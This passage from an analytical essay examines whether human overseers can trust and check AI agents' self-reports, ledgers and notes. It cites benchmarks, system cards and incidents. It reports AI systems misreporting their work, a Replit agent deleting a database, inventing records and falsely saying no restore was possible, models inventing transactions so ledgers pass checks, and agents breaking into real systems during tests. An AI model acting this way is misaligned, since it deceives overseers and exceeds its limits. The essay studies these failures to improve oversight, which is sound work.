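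System cards provide the numbers that METR's summary lacks, but those numbers come from artificial situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats a model's misrepresentation of its work as interference with human supervision. One test counts misleading statements in the final message after a coding task, such as false reports of completed actions or of verification. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as Astra. In another test, the model needs a search tool that isn't working, and GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to admit this.

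These are large improvements over a single generation. But the ratios don't measure how often either model misreports its work in practice. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to elicit dishonesty, and it ran the tests without the standard instructions against deception that its products include.

One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring what an overseer needs to know. In it, a model summarizes the transcript of a coding job containing failures that a user would probably miss, such as tests that didn't pass. According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology firm that read Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 wrote a dishonest summary 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

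This is more useful than a general accuracy rate because every case in the test contains something the reader should be told. In the earlier example, an agent carried out 20 bad actions and the reviewer caught 90% of those that appeared in the record. If bad actions appeared in the record as often as Sonnet 4.6 wrote honest summaries, she would catch about 6 of the 20, compared with about 17 at Fable 5's rate.

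The comparison is loose because the test counts summaries, not individual failures. The test also leaves out one of the four faults almost entirely. The failures are already in the transcript for the model to find, but an agent at work can't disclose a fault it never noticed. A model could score perfectly on the test and still write "No effect on other countries" in good faith.

In an automated audit of about 3,200 investigations per model, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had improved greatly on deception, important omissions and failure to disclose bad behaviour. The only measure of misleading conduct that didn't improve was how often the model misrepresented files, tool outputs or earlier messages. These misrepresentations are mainly errors, and the slight increase in them was within the noise. Anthropic also reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer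 it was unsure of. Some of the model's new openness is also unhelpful to readers, because it sometimes admits to problems in an over-dramatic or distracting way.

Deliberate falsehood is harder to measure, since someone has to compare a statement with the reasoning behind it. The UK government's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison in a test where models had to continue research that was already being sabotaged. It found a discrepancy between reasoning and output in 1.6% of cases for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 15.6% for its Mythos 5. Such comparisons depend on the model being candid in its reasoning text. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there, so a lower rate of detected falsehood could partly reflect reasoning text that reveals less.

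Good test scores also don't fully carry over to daily work. When Anthropic planted flaws in datasets or in the code that processed them, Mythos 5 did as well as Opus 5, which pointed out the problem every time. Yet *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's review of 886 real internal sessions, describes Mythos 5 skipping checks that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. The review identifies recurring patterns but doesn't establish how common they are. Together, the findings suggest that a model can reliably report planted flaws and still be less reliable at disclosing that it skipped a check.

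### The Replit database

A well-known case from 2025 shows how much can depend on one false statement. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells it from a report in Fortune. The investor Jason Lemkin was using a Replit coding agent to build a prototype on top of a database of business contacts. He set limits and wrote the most important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created about 4,000 records of people who didn't exist. When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent falsely told him that he couldn't.

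The invented records did a different kind of damage from the false answer. Someone who distrusts an agent's description will probably check the database, but this agent had also written to the database, so it was not independent evidence. A quick look at the number of entries could have reassured him when it should have alarmed him.

Huang describes the fabrication as an attempt to cover the damage. That may be right, but the sequence of events doesn't prove it. The agent's false claim that the data could not be restored is even harder to classify. The agent may have had information showing that a restore was possible, or it may have been wrong about what Replit's systems could do, and Lemkin could not have told which from the claim alone. Trying to restore the data would have exposed the falsehood, whereas asking the agent more questions might only have produced more confident text.

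This single case involves an agent a year older than the models in the 2026 system cards. It is useful evidence of how serious a false report can be, but very weak evidence of how often agents write them.

### The case that AI records are better than human ones

Defenders of AI-written records can reply that the records programmers write usually aren't very good either. Programmers often leave the description of a change almost blank, put off the documentation, and forget to update it when the code changes. They also embellish. The engineer who fixed the delivery dates by hand might have written only "fix time zone bug", and five weeks later nobody would have known which countries she had meant to affect. The agent's statement about other countries was wrong, but it gave the person investigating the fault a specific claim to test.

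An agent can write such a description for every change, at almost no cost, and it doesn't get bored. The two comparisons with human authors give this case limited support. Agents' descriptions were about as close to the code as people's, and their commit messages were somewhat closer. Neither study measured how often human documentation is missing or out of date, so that part of the argument rests on programmers' common experience.

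An AI agent's false claim about its own actions should be easier to expose than a person's, because the agent's transcript records the commands it ran. When a programmer says "I checked it against last year's orders", there is no record of whether they did. If an agent writes the same sentence without running the check, the transcript will contain no command for it. This only helps if the agent can't edit the transcript and somebody compares it with the description, so a reader who opens only the description doesn't benefit.

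Using agents doesn't by itself keep documents from going stale either. Pham and Ghaleb looked at the functions and classes (named building blocks of a program) that pull requests introduced. Later commits removed 7.3% of those written by agents, after a median of 3 days, and 4.1% of those written by people, after a median of 34 days. They suggest that this is partly because agents do more work on tests and documentation, which change quickly anyway. A description of short-lived code goes out of date sooner. Most programmers wouldn't put up with rewriting it each time, but an agent can do so if someone has set it up to.

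A human author has one advantage that similarity scores don't measure. She can usually answer questions about her work months later, partly from memory, and her colleagues know how far to trust her. A new run of an agent has to reconstruct the answer from the records the earlier run left, including any false ones.

Different people leave different things out of their records, but one model may write the records for a whole company. If it tends not to mention skipped tests, that omission could appear in every department, and comparing records between teams would not reveal it. The uniformity can also help, because once somebody notices the omission, the operator knows what to look for in the other records.

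## Bookkeeping: ledgers that balance and are still wrong

An overseer who doubts an agent's description of a code change can look at the code. A ledger entry is harder to check because it is itself the account of what happened, and the event is usually over.

Bookkeepers have two old safeguards against wrong entries. In double entry, they record every transaction in at least two accounts, with equal debits and credits. When a shop sells a lamp for 400 and banks the money, the bookkeeper debits the cash account by 400 (the shop has more cash) and credits sales revenue by 400 (it has earned more). Total debits must therefore equal total credits, and if they don't, there is a mistake. In a bank reconciliation, the bookkeeper compares the ledger's cash account with the bank's statement and explains any difference.

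### A duplicate sale and two ways to repair it

Suppose an agent keeps the shop's books and records the 400 lamp sale twice. The shop had revenue of 5,000 and costs of 3,000 this month, and it has 10,000 in the bank. The ledger shows revenue of 5,400 and cash of 10,400. Its debits still equal its credits because the duplicate entry also balances. The error shows up only when someone compares the ledger with the bank statement, which shows 400 less cash.

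The correct fix is to reverse the duplicate by debiting sales revenue and crediting cash. But the agent could instead debit 400 to "miscellaneous expense" and credit cash, as though the shop had paid for something.

| | Before repair | Duplicate reversed | False expense added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in the ledger | 10,400 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cash on the bank statement | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
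| Revenue | 5,400 | 5,000 | 5,400 |
| Costs | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,400 |
| Profit | 2,400 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Either repair makes the ledger match the bank and gives the correct profit. But the false expense leaves revenue overstated by 400 and adds a cost that nobody incurred. The owner may pay sales tax on a sale that never took place, and a lender who goes by revenue will think the shop sells 8% more than it does.

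A thorough reconciliation would catch this one. The bank statement has one deposit of 400 and no payment of 400, while the ledger has two deposits and a payment. An overseer who compares only the closing balances will miss it. Even line-by-line matching only tests whether money moved, not what it was for. If the agent books a repair bill as equipment, every line on the bank statement still matches an entry in the ledger.

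How far a clean reconciliation should reassure anyone depends on how often a wrong ledger would also come out clean. Say that 10% of monthly ledgers contain a serious error and that 80% of those errors leave a visible mismatch. If the bookkeeper leaves mismatches in place for someone to investigate, the chance that a ledger without one is wrong is:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2%

If the bookkeeper instead adjusts the entries until they match, every ledger balances, but the chance that a given ledger is wrong is still 10%. Internal consistency is therefore weak evidence when one party writes every entry. This is one reason firms traditionally don't let the person who handles the money also keep the books.

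### A year of real books

In July 2025, Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, came across an answer to whether AI systems force ledgers to balance while running a test called AccountingBench. Models had to close the books each month, which means completing the entries, reconciling the accounts and fixing the balances. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, Penrose used a year of data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared the models' results with a certified accountant's figures. After the first month's close, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's.

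Results got worse in later months. Each month starts from the previous month's balances, so an amount that a model put in the wrong account in February was still there in March, along with new mistakes. When an account would not reconcile, models sometimes added unrelated or invented transactions to close the gap, and the automatic check then passed. The false expense of 400 in the shop example would be one of these invented transactions.

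The result is outdated as a measure of ability, because developers have released several generations of models since, and it comes from one company's books. The false entries are more worrying than the scores, because they depend partly on how the operator sets up the work. If the operator accepts a month's books only once they reconcile, and gives the agent no easy way to report that they don't, a false entry becomes the quickest way to finish.

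### APEX-Accounting

The most detailed recent test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, July 2026), gave nine models 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies, each shown as it stood at the end of a month. The tasks included posting invoices, reconciling accounts and calculating costs that a company had incurred but not yet paid. For each task, the models got a short request with no list of files and no method, and had to find the evidence among dozens of spreadsheets and PDFs. Forty-two accounting experts created the companies and tasks, and wrote an average of about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Another AI model marked the answers and agreed with a panel of experts on 97% of criteria.

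The main score, Mean Criteria@3, is the share of criteria that a model's answers meet, averaged over three attempts at each task. An answer that meets six of ten criteria scores 60%, even if failing the other four makes it useless. The strictest score, Pass^8, is the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion in all eight of its attempts.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best main score, 56.4%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 with 52.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 51.5%. On the strictest score, no model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.6%, or about four tasks. Fable 5 got a task entirely right in 9.5% of its attempts. On 58% of the tasks, no model got everything right in any attempt.

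Frontier models scored consistently high on the original pool of 599 tasks, so Benchek and colleagues kept only the companies on which three of those models did worst. The results above therefore don't mean that an agent gets 97% of ordinary bookkeeping wrong. The tasks are hard but fair. When independent accountants solved 20 of them from scratch, their answers differed from the official ones on only 3 of 276 criteria.

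Benchek and colleagues also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask a question, because these were few and would have needed a person to reply. The choice is understandable, but it leaves out whether an agent refuses or asks when it should, which an overseer would very much want to know. In the shop, an agent that writes "the ledger is 400 above the bank and I can't find out why" is far more useful than one that produces a tidy reconciliation.

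One published attempt shows how a matching balance can mislead a model. When a law firm pays costs for clients and expects to recover them, it should record them as an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile the firm's list of these advances with its general ledger, and both showed $0.00. The model reported that they agreed, proposed relabelling $2,950 in a worksheet, and concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. But the firm had wrongly booked $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense instead of as advances, so both sides of the comparison were missing the same amount. The model had found the bills but never opened the document that settled how to treat them. Benchek and colleagues say that it took the zero balance as evidence that nothing was wrong.

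An overseer who saw only the model's final message would have read that the balances reconciled. This was true but incomplete, though nothing suggests that the model knew what it had left out.

In a sample of 74 failures by the top three models, mistakes in reasoning accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures, and no failure came from misusing a tool. For instance, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted to a particular use. The sample is small and covers only low-scoring attempts, which an AI model sorted. Still, mistakes of this kind are awkward for an overseer, because the entry balances whether or not the donor gave permission.

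Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since July. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, a later version of the leaderboard, gives a top score of 71.5%. Some of this large increase may come from changes to the test, because the later version has 100 tasks instead of 160 and averages four attempts instead of three. Even on the later version, the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. Newer models also score poorly on tax work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 professional tax assignments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first, meeting at least 95% of the marking criteria in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

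Mercor, which built APEX-Accounting, sells data for training AI models, and a test that models fail is good advertising for that data. Its partner Ramp sells Stack, an AI platform for accountants. According to Kern, Bennett and colleagues' *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (2026), the benchmark builds on an evaluation system Ramp developed while building Stack, though they did not test Stack itself. Outsiders can check part of the work using the published task, files and marking criteria for one company.

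Digits, a seller with a different interest, reaches a much more favorable conclusion. Its *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that models sorted 2,000 transactions from four businesses into accounts better than outsourced accountants did. Digits sells a ledger run by AI agents, which it says does better still. The two results are compatible. Most transactions are routine, and a model may well handle repetitive ones, such as software subscriptions, more reliably than a bored clerk. APEX-Accounting deliberately concentrates on cases where the routine treatment is wrong. An operator needs to know how many of those cases it has and whether anyone can tell them apart from the rest.

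### When the summary does not follow from the books

Most overseers read summaries of a ledger, such as the balance sheet, rather than every entry. A balance sheet lists what a business owns and owes on a given date. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the balance sheet a model reports follows from the model's own entries.

Researchers gave six models bundles of invoices, contracts, bank statements and other papers from invented businesses. For each bundle, a model had to write the ledger entries, cite the documents behind each entry, and report the closing balance sheet. The researchers then scored both the balance sheet the model reported and one that a simple program computed by adding the model's entries to the opening balances one by one.

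On the 480 bundles without planted contradictions, DeepSeek Chat reported a correct balance sheet 6.7% of the time, but replaying its entries gave a correct one 47.3% of the time. Three other models had gaps of 26 to 31 percentage points. GPT-5 had almost no gap (46.5% reported, 46.3% replayed). Grok 4.3 had a smaller gap, but it submitted only 40% of the expected entries, so its balance sheets matched incomplete books.

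For these four models, the summary was much less reliable than the underlying books. Operators can easily avoid this problem by letting ordinary accounting software compute the balance sheet from the entries, as it already does. The gap matters more when an agent types the figures into a board paper or an email and nobody recalculates them. Replaying the entries would not expose the false expense of 400, however, because that entry would replay without an error.

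Tracing an entry back to its evidence was harder for the models. In a smaller set of bundles, when Gemini 3 Flash got an entry's accounts and amount right, it still cited the wrong documents 52% of the time. Firmer instructions to cite carefully lowered that rate by only 1.4 points. An overseer who followed such a citation would open the wrong invoice and might conclude that a correct entry was false. If the invoices were similar, the overseer might instead conclude that the wrong one supported the entry.

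In one experiment, a program compared balance sheets reported by three models with the replayed entries. When they disagreed, it listed the differences and allowed the model one revision. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 points. But some bundles contained a deliberate contradiction, such as two documents with different closing balances, and the model was supposed to flag it and produce no balance sheet. The share of these contradictions correctly identified fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 and 13 for Gemini. Only 23 bundles were of this kind, so Haiku's drop amounts to about 12 bundles, and Gemini's could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues explain that a list of differences pushes the model to reconcile the figures instead of checking whether the documents can be reconciled.

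This fits what happened in AccountingBench. A check that returns only "these don't match" can make the books more consistent but less honest. FinBalance, which came from Oxford and universities in India, did not use the strongest models available in 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to newer ones.

Models can also report errors that aren't there. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could tell if the financial statements of large American companies were consistent. In nine of fourteen complete runs, the model wrongly reported errors in 95% to 100% of the clean statements, making it as uninformative as a reviewer who rejects everything. One model raised no false alarms and found every planted error, but it found only 79% of them when the figures were rounded as in a real report.

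### The Post Office and Horizon

Long before anyone used AI agents for bookkeeping, the British Post Office had a computer ledger that was sometimes wrong, and it trusted the ledger over the people who ran its branches. In 1999 it began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, were liable for shortfalls. If Horizon showed more cash than the branch's safe held, the Post Office generally treated the difference as money the subpostmaster owed or had stolen. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, most of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

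Some of Horizon's errors were as simple as the duplicate sale. In 2015, at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, the screen stopped responding while a member of staff was recording an £8,000 cash delivery. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The ledger then overstated the branch's cash by £24,000.

Independent evidence can't protect people from a wrong ledger if the organisation has already decided to believe the ledger. In the shop example, the bookkeeper trusts the bank statement and looks for the mistake in the ledger. The Post Office had similar evidence, because people could count the cash in the safe, but it trusted the ledger instead.

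Like the models in AccountingBench, subpostmasters were under pressure to make the figures agree, but they had far more at stake. They had to sign off their accounts before they could start a new accounting period. Some declared cash they didn't have so that the branch would balance and could stay open, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. She eventually pleaded guilty to false accounting.

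Fujitsu staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the detailed data that might have shown where a shortfall came from.

The law made this imbalance worse. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, thought the requirement impractical, and Parliament repealed it while the Post Office was installing Horizon in its branches. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A defendant only has to produce some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution must then show that the system was reliable. But a subpostmaster who could see only her own screen had little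 chance of finding that evidence.

In December 2019, after 555 claimants had sued the Post Office, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused discrepancies in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024. The rulings and the Act left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how to change it without making prosecutors prove the reliability of every text message and breathalyser reading. The call closed in April 2025 and did not itself change the law.

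Horizon's errors left a visible gap between the ledger and the cash in the safe, but an agent with permission to post adjusting entries could close such a gap in the books before anyone asked about it. The presumption would also be a poor fit for an agent's ledger. When Horizon recorded one delivery four times, the software was faulty, and someone with the right data could prove it. An agent that books a repair as equipment may be running as its developer intended, so proof that the system was working properly would be little evidence that the entry was right.

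## Whether people can read what the systems write

The subpostmasters could not see the data that might have cleared them. More often, people who oversee agents can open nearly every record but lack the time to read them. This is partly why the third premise holds that people cannot check enough of these records against independent evidence.

### Twenty minutes or two and a half

Suppose the online shop has five reviewers who each spend four hours a day on changes that agents submit. Together they have 1,200 minutes. At 60 changes a day, each change gets 20 minutes. If the number of changes rises eightfold, each gets 2.5 minutes:

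1,200 ÷ 60 = 20 minutes

1,200 ÷ 480 = 2.5 minutes

An Anthropic engineer's daily code output has grown about eightfold since 2024, measured in lines rather than changes. If the number of changes grew as much and total review time stayed the same, a reviewer who once had 20 minutes for each change would have 2.5. She could once read the description, go through the altered lines and perhaps run the program. Now she would only have time to read the description and glance at the code, so she would mostly rely on the agent's account of its own work.

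With the same people and hours, the shop can only let a backlog grow, read less carefully, read a sample, or accept fewer changes. A backlog postpones the choice among the other three. If the reviewers insist on spending 20 minutes on each change, 420 changes a day go unread, and after 20 working days 8,400 are waiting, which would take another 140 days to read.

Choosing between quick reading and sampling is harder. Say that a 20-minute review finds 80% of faults. If the reviewers gave 20 minutes each to 60 of the 480 changes, picked at random, they would find about 10% of all the faults. Reading all 480 for 2.5 minutes each would take the same total time, and would find more if a quick look catches more than one fault in ten. It may well catch that many of the slips that are visible on the page. But to catch the false claim that the Norwegian fix had no effect on other countries, a reviewer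 has to search the rest of the program and discover that Swedish orders use the same function. Quick reading could miss nearly every fault of that kind, and the reviewers would never learn how many they had missed, whereas a sample would give them an estimate.

The shop could accept fewer changes, which would keep the review intact but give up most of the speed it wanted from its agents. It could also hire 35 more reviewers or have another AI system do some of the reading.

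### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company provided the data but took no part in the analysis.

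| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Pull requests in the whole company | 1 | 3.1 times |
| People who review | 1 | 1.5 times |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

So the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, which means a reviewer would have had to read well over twice as much code to cover everything.

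Percentages understate the change in one respect and overstate it in another. For every 100 pull requests before the target, the company had about 310 in April 2026. People commented on roughly 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the 310, so in total they did more commenting than before. But the number that no other person reviewed went from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. (This is approximate, since the percentages and the volumes may not cover exactly the same months.)

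Much of the remaining review was approval without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve a change silently after reading it carefully and finding no problems, so the figures can't establish that reviewers had stopped reading. But it seems unlikely that only the changes that needed no comment had increased.

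The company also had a temporary backlog. At its worst, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge, but the delay later shrank. For pull requests that got a written human comment, the same measure rose from 63 hours before the increase to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company caught up by carefully reviewing a smaller share of its changes, without making that review any faster.

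Some of their results suggest that reviewers don't simply approve AI code without scrutiny. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, the ones labelled as AI-authored drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. This is elapsed time, though, and a pull request can spend most of it waiting for someone to come back to it.

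The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and it had many new projects, where the gains were largest. Few firms are therefore likely to have raised output this much, and a firm with a smaller increase would have less to review.

### What flat revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, though one would expect it to rise if people were reviewing less carefully and more faults were getting through. The merge rate also changed little, falling from 91% to 85%, but it is a poor measure of quality when the review that decides what to merge has become more lenient.

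A revert can happen only after someone has noticed the fault and decided to undo the change instead of patching it:

reverts = faults merged × share noticed × share undone

Suppose engineers used to merge 100 faults in every 10,000 changes, noticed 60 of them and reverted 30. If they now merge 200 faults in every 10,000 changes but still notice 60 and revert 30, the revert rate stays the same even though twice as many faults were merged.

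How likely this is depends on the fault. If a change crashes the checkout page, someone will notice within the hour whether or not anybody reviewed it, so the flat rate is decent evidence that such faults did not become much more common. It is much weaker evidence about faults with less obvious effects. The shop's delivery-date fault took five weeks to appear because it occurred only when the clocks went back. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes by the same author in the same project, but only within 7 or 14 days of a merge, so that check would have missed this fault too. They found nothing alarming within those periods, because although a fix followed an AI-authored change somewhat more often than other changes, so did a new feature, by almost the same margin.

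Agents may also have made bugs so easy to patch that engineers undo fewer changes. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, AI use had raised each developer's bug-fix pull requests 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Without access to the company's issue tracker, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones.

Quality may also have held, either because agents wrote sound code or because automated reviewers caught what people no longer looked for. Or human review may never have found many faults, in which case cutting it did little harm only because it was already close to nominal. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having people examine random samples of merged changes from 2025 and 2026 with equal care. He et al. claim only that their evidence speaks against a sudden drop in quality, and they seem right to say that they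 cannot rule out problems that did not lead to reverts.

### How general the pressure is

Reviewers elsewhere describe the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers with heavy review loads, who described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

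*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and measured the share of pull requests that someone other than the author had formally reviewed. The share stayed at around 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI. It was typically lower for those with such traces, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors probably account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

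This matters because an operator can more easily check the work of a few prolific people closely than slow everyone down. The results were worse in *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, where people closed without any explicit review most of the pull requests that a person and an AI had written together. Neither study's data would show whether a reviewer had read the code but left no record of it.

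Adding an automated reviewer doesn't necessarily save people time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that when projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers' workload rose by about 14%. Contributors submitted more pull requests afterwards, and those from bots also got larger.

Only estimates are available for office documents. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, by Tate and Yang, draws on a panel discussion with people from industry. Writing a good draft used to take about 80% of the effort and reviewing it 20%, and they think AI has roughly reversed these shares. A person with no expertise in a subject can produce a plausible 50-page report on it in half an hour, which an expert then spends hours correcting. Some reviewers told Tate and Yang that they sometimes "let it go".

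### Doctors and the notes they sign

Doctors who use an AI scribe have a much shorter text to check. The scribe listens to the consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. The doctor was in the room, so she can also check the note against her own memory. If doctors still miss errors in these notes, the amount of text is unlikely to be the main reason.

Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, argues that physicians' review of AI-written notes fails. In a trial at University of California, Davis Health, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a note and signed nearly one note in seven without changing anything. Bala takes this as a sign that their vigilance is slipping.

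The primary study supports the figures but not necessarily that interpretation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians who volunteered to use an AI scribe in July and August 2024 and produced 7,545 notes with it. Because of technical problems, the scribe's vendor could supply editing data for only 960 of those notes. Physicians left 143 of these (14.9%) unedited.

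The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them. If doctors edited only to correct errors, about two thirds of notes should have gone out unchanged. The actual share was far lower, so physicians must have changed many drafts that they had no serious complaint about. Whether a note was edited doesn't show whether a doctor read it all, since an unedited note may simply have been a good one, and a doctor can add a line at the end and sign without reading the rest.

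How much physicians edit seems to depend on their habits as well as on errors in the text. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat doctors edited far more than family doctors, so specialty explains some of this spread, but probably not all of it.

What an overseer would want to know is how often doctors signed a note that contained a dangerous error. In the rated drafts, 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction to take aspirin that the doctor had never given. If the unedited notes were just as likely to contain one, about 60 of the 7,545 notes went into patients' files with a serious error and no edits at all:

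7,545 × 0.149 × 0.053 ≈ 60

The number is zero if doctors left only correct notes unedited. The published figures do not show whether they did, because Taylor and colleagues did not match the ratings to the edits.

Other research suggests that doctors do read for substance. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which covers 200 consultations, they most often changed clinical facts such as orders for tests and procedures (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), and seldom changed the style (7.2%). *For the record*, a literature review, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition. That is substantive oversight, although a garbled word is easier to spot than a fluent sentence about a disease the patient doesn't have. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to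 notice.

Reading the drafts takes little time. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates 3.1 hours for all 248 notes, or 45 seconds each. Editing takes longer. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes per draft. At these rates, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would need 15 minutes to read her notes and 90 minutes to edit them.

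In the emergency department, doctors added about eight times as many words as they deleted. They could supply what the draft had left out because they had heard the patient say it. An engineer reviewing an agent's change has no such memory, so review is probably less effective for agents' changes than it was for the clinical drafts.

### Records that nobody read for weeks

Finally, a complete and accurate record may exist, but nobody looks at it. Two incidents from 2026 show how long this can last and what ended it.

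In June, during internal training and evaluation, an experimental OpenAI model had to find out how much government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands on the server, retrieved non-public files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

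Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, dates the break-in to 18 June and reports that OpenAI says it discovered it on 11 August, 54 days later. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI began reviewing its earlier runs because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to emails that the government later tabled in parliament and that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order. Two months after the break-in, OpenAI could list individual actions, down to a small test file that the model had created and read back, so the record of the run must have kept the commands or their results.

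Thirty more days passed before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that the agency running Medicare keeps for security tips from the public, and staff opened the message about 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

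Even after someone had read the record, the first account of it was unreliable. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Either the first review missed the credentials or OpenAI used the word differently in the two texts.

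Anthropic's records went unread for longer, though the company acted quickly once it read them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies on what should have been a sealed network. The network was open to the internet by mistake, and in six runs the models got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

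| | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Records that existed | Records of training and evaluation runs | Transcripts and network logs |
| First incident | 18 June | April |
| Someone read the record | 11 August | 23–24 July |
| What prompted the reading | OpenAI's own Hugging Face incident | OpenAI's disclosure of that incident |
| Delay before reading | 54 days | About 12 to 16 weeks |
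| Delay before telling those affected | 30 days | 3 days (one could not be reached at first) |

The evidence in Anthropic's transcripts was clear. In all four runs against one company, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. In another run, a model wrote that publishing a booby-trapped software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing, so these transcripts were probably the best chance anyone had of finding out what had happened.

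Random checks would almost certainly have missed all this. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and only six involved a break-in. Someone who read 1,000 runs picked at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. She would need to read about 15,400 for an even chance. At 20 minutes per run, that would take the shop's five reviewers roughly a working year.

Yet Anthropic needed about a day, too little time for people to have read the runs one after another. It was checking whether a model had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed, and it could have asked that question in April. Anthropic accepts that real-time monitoring would have helped to find the problem sooner, and that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

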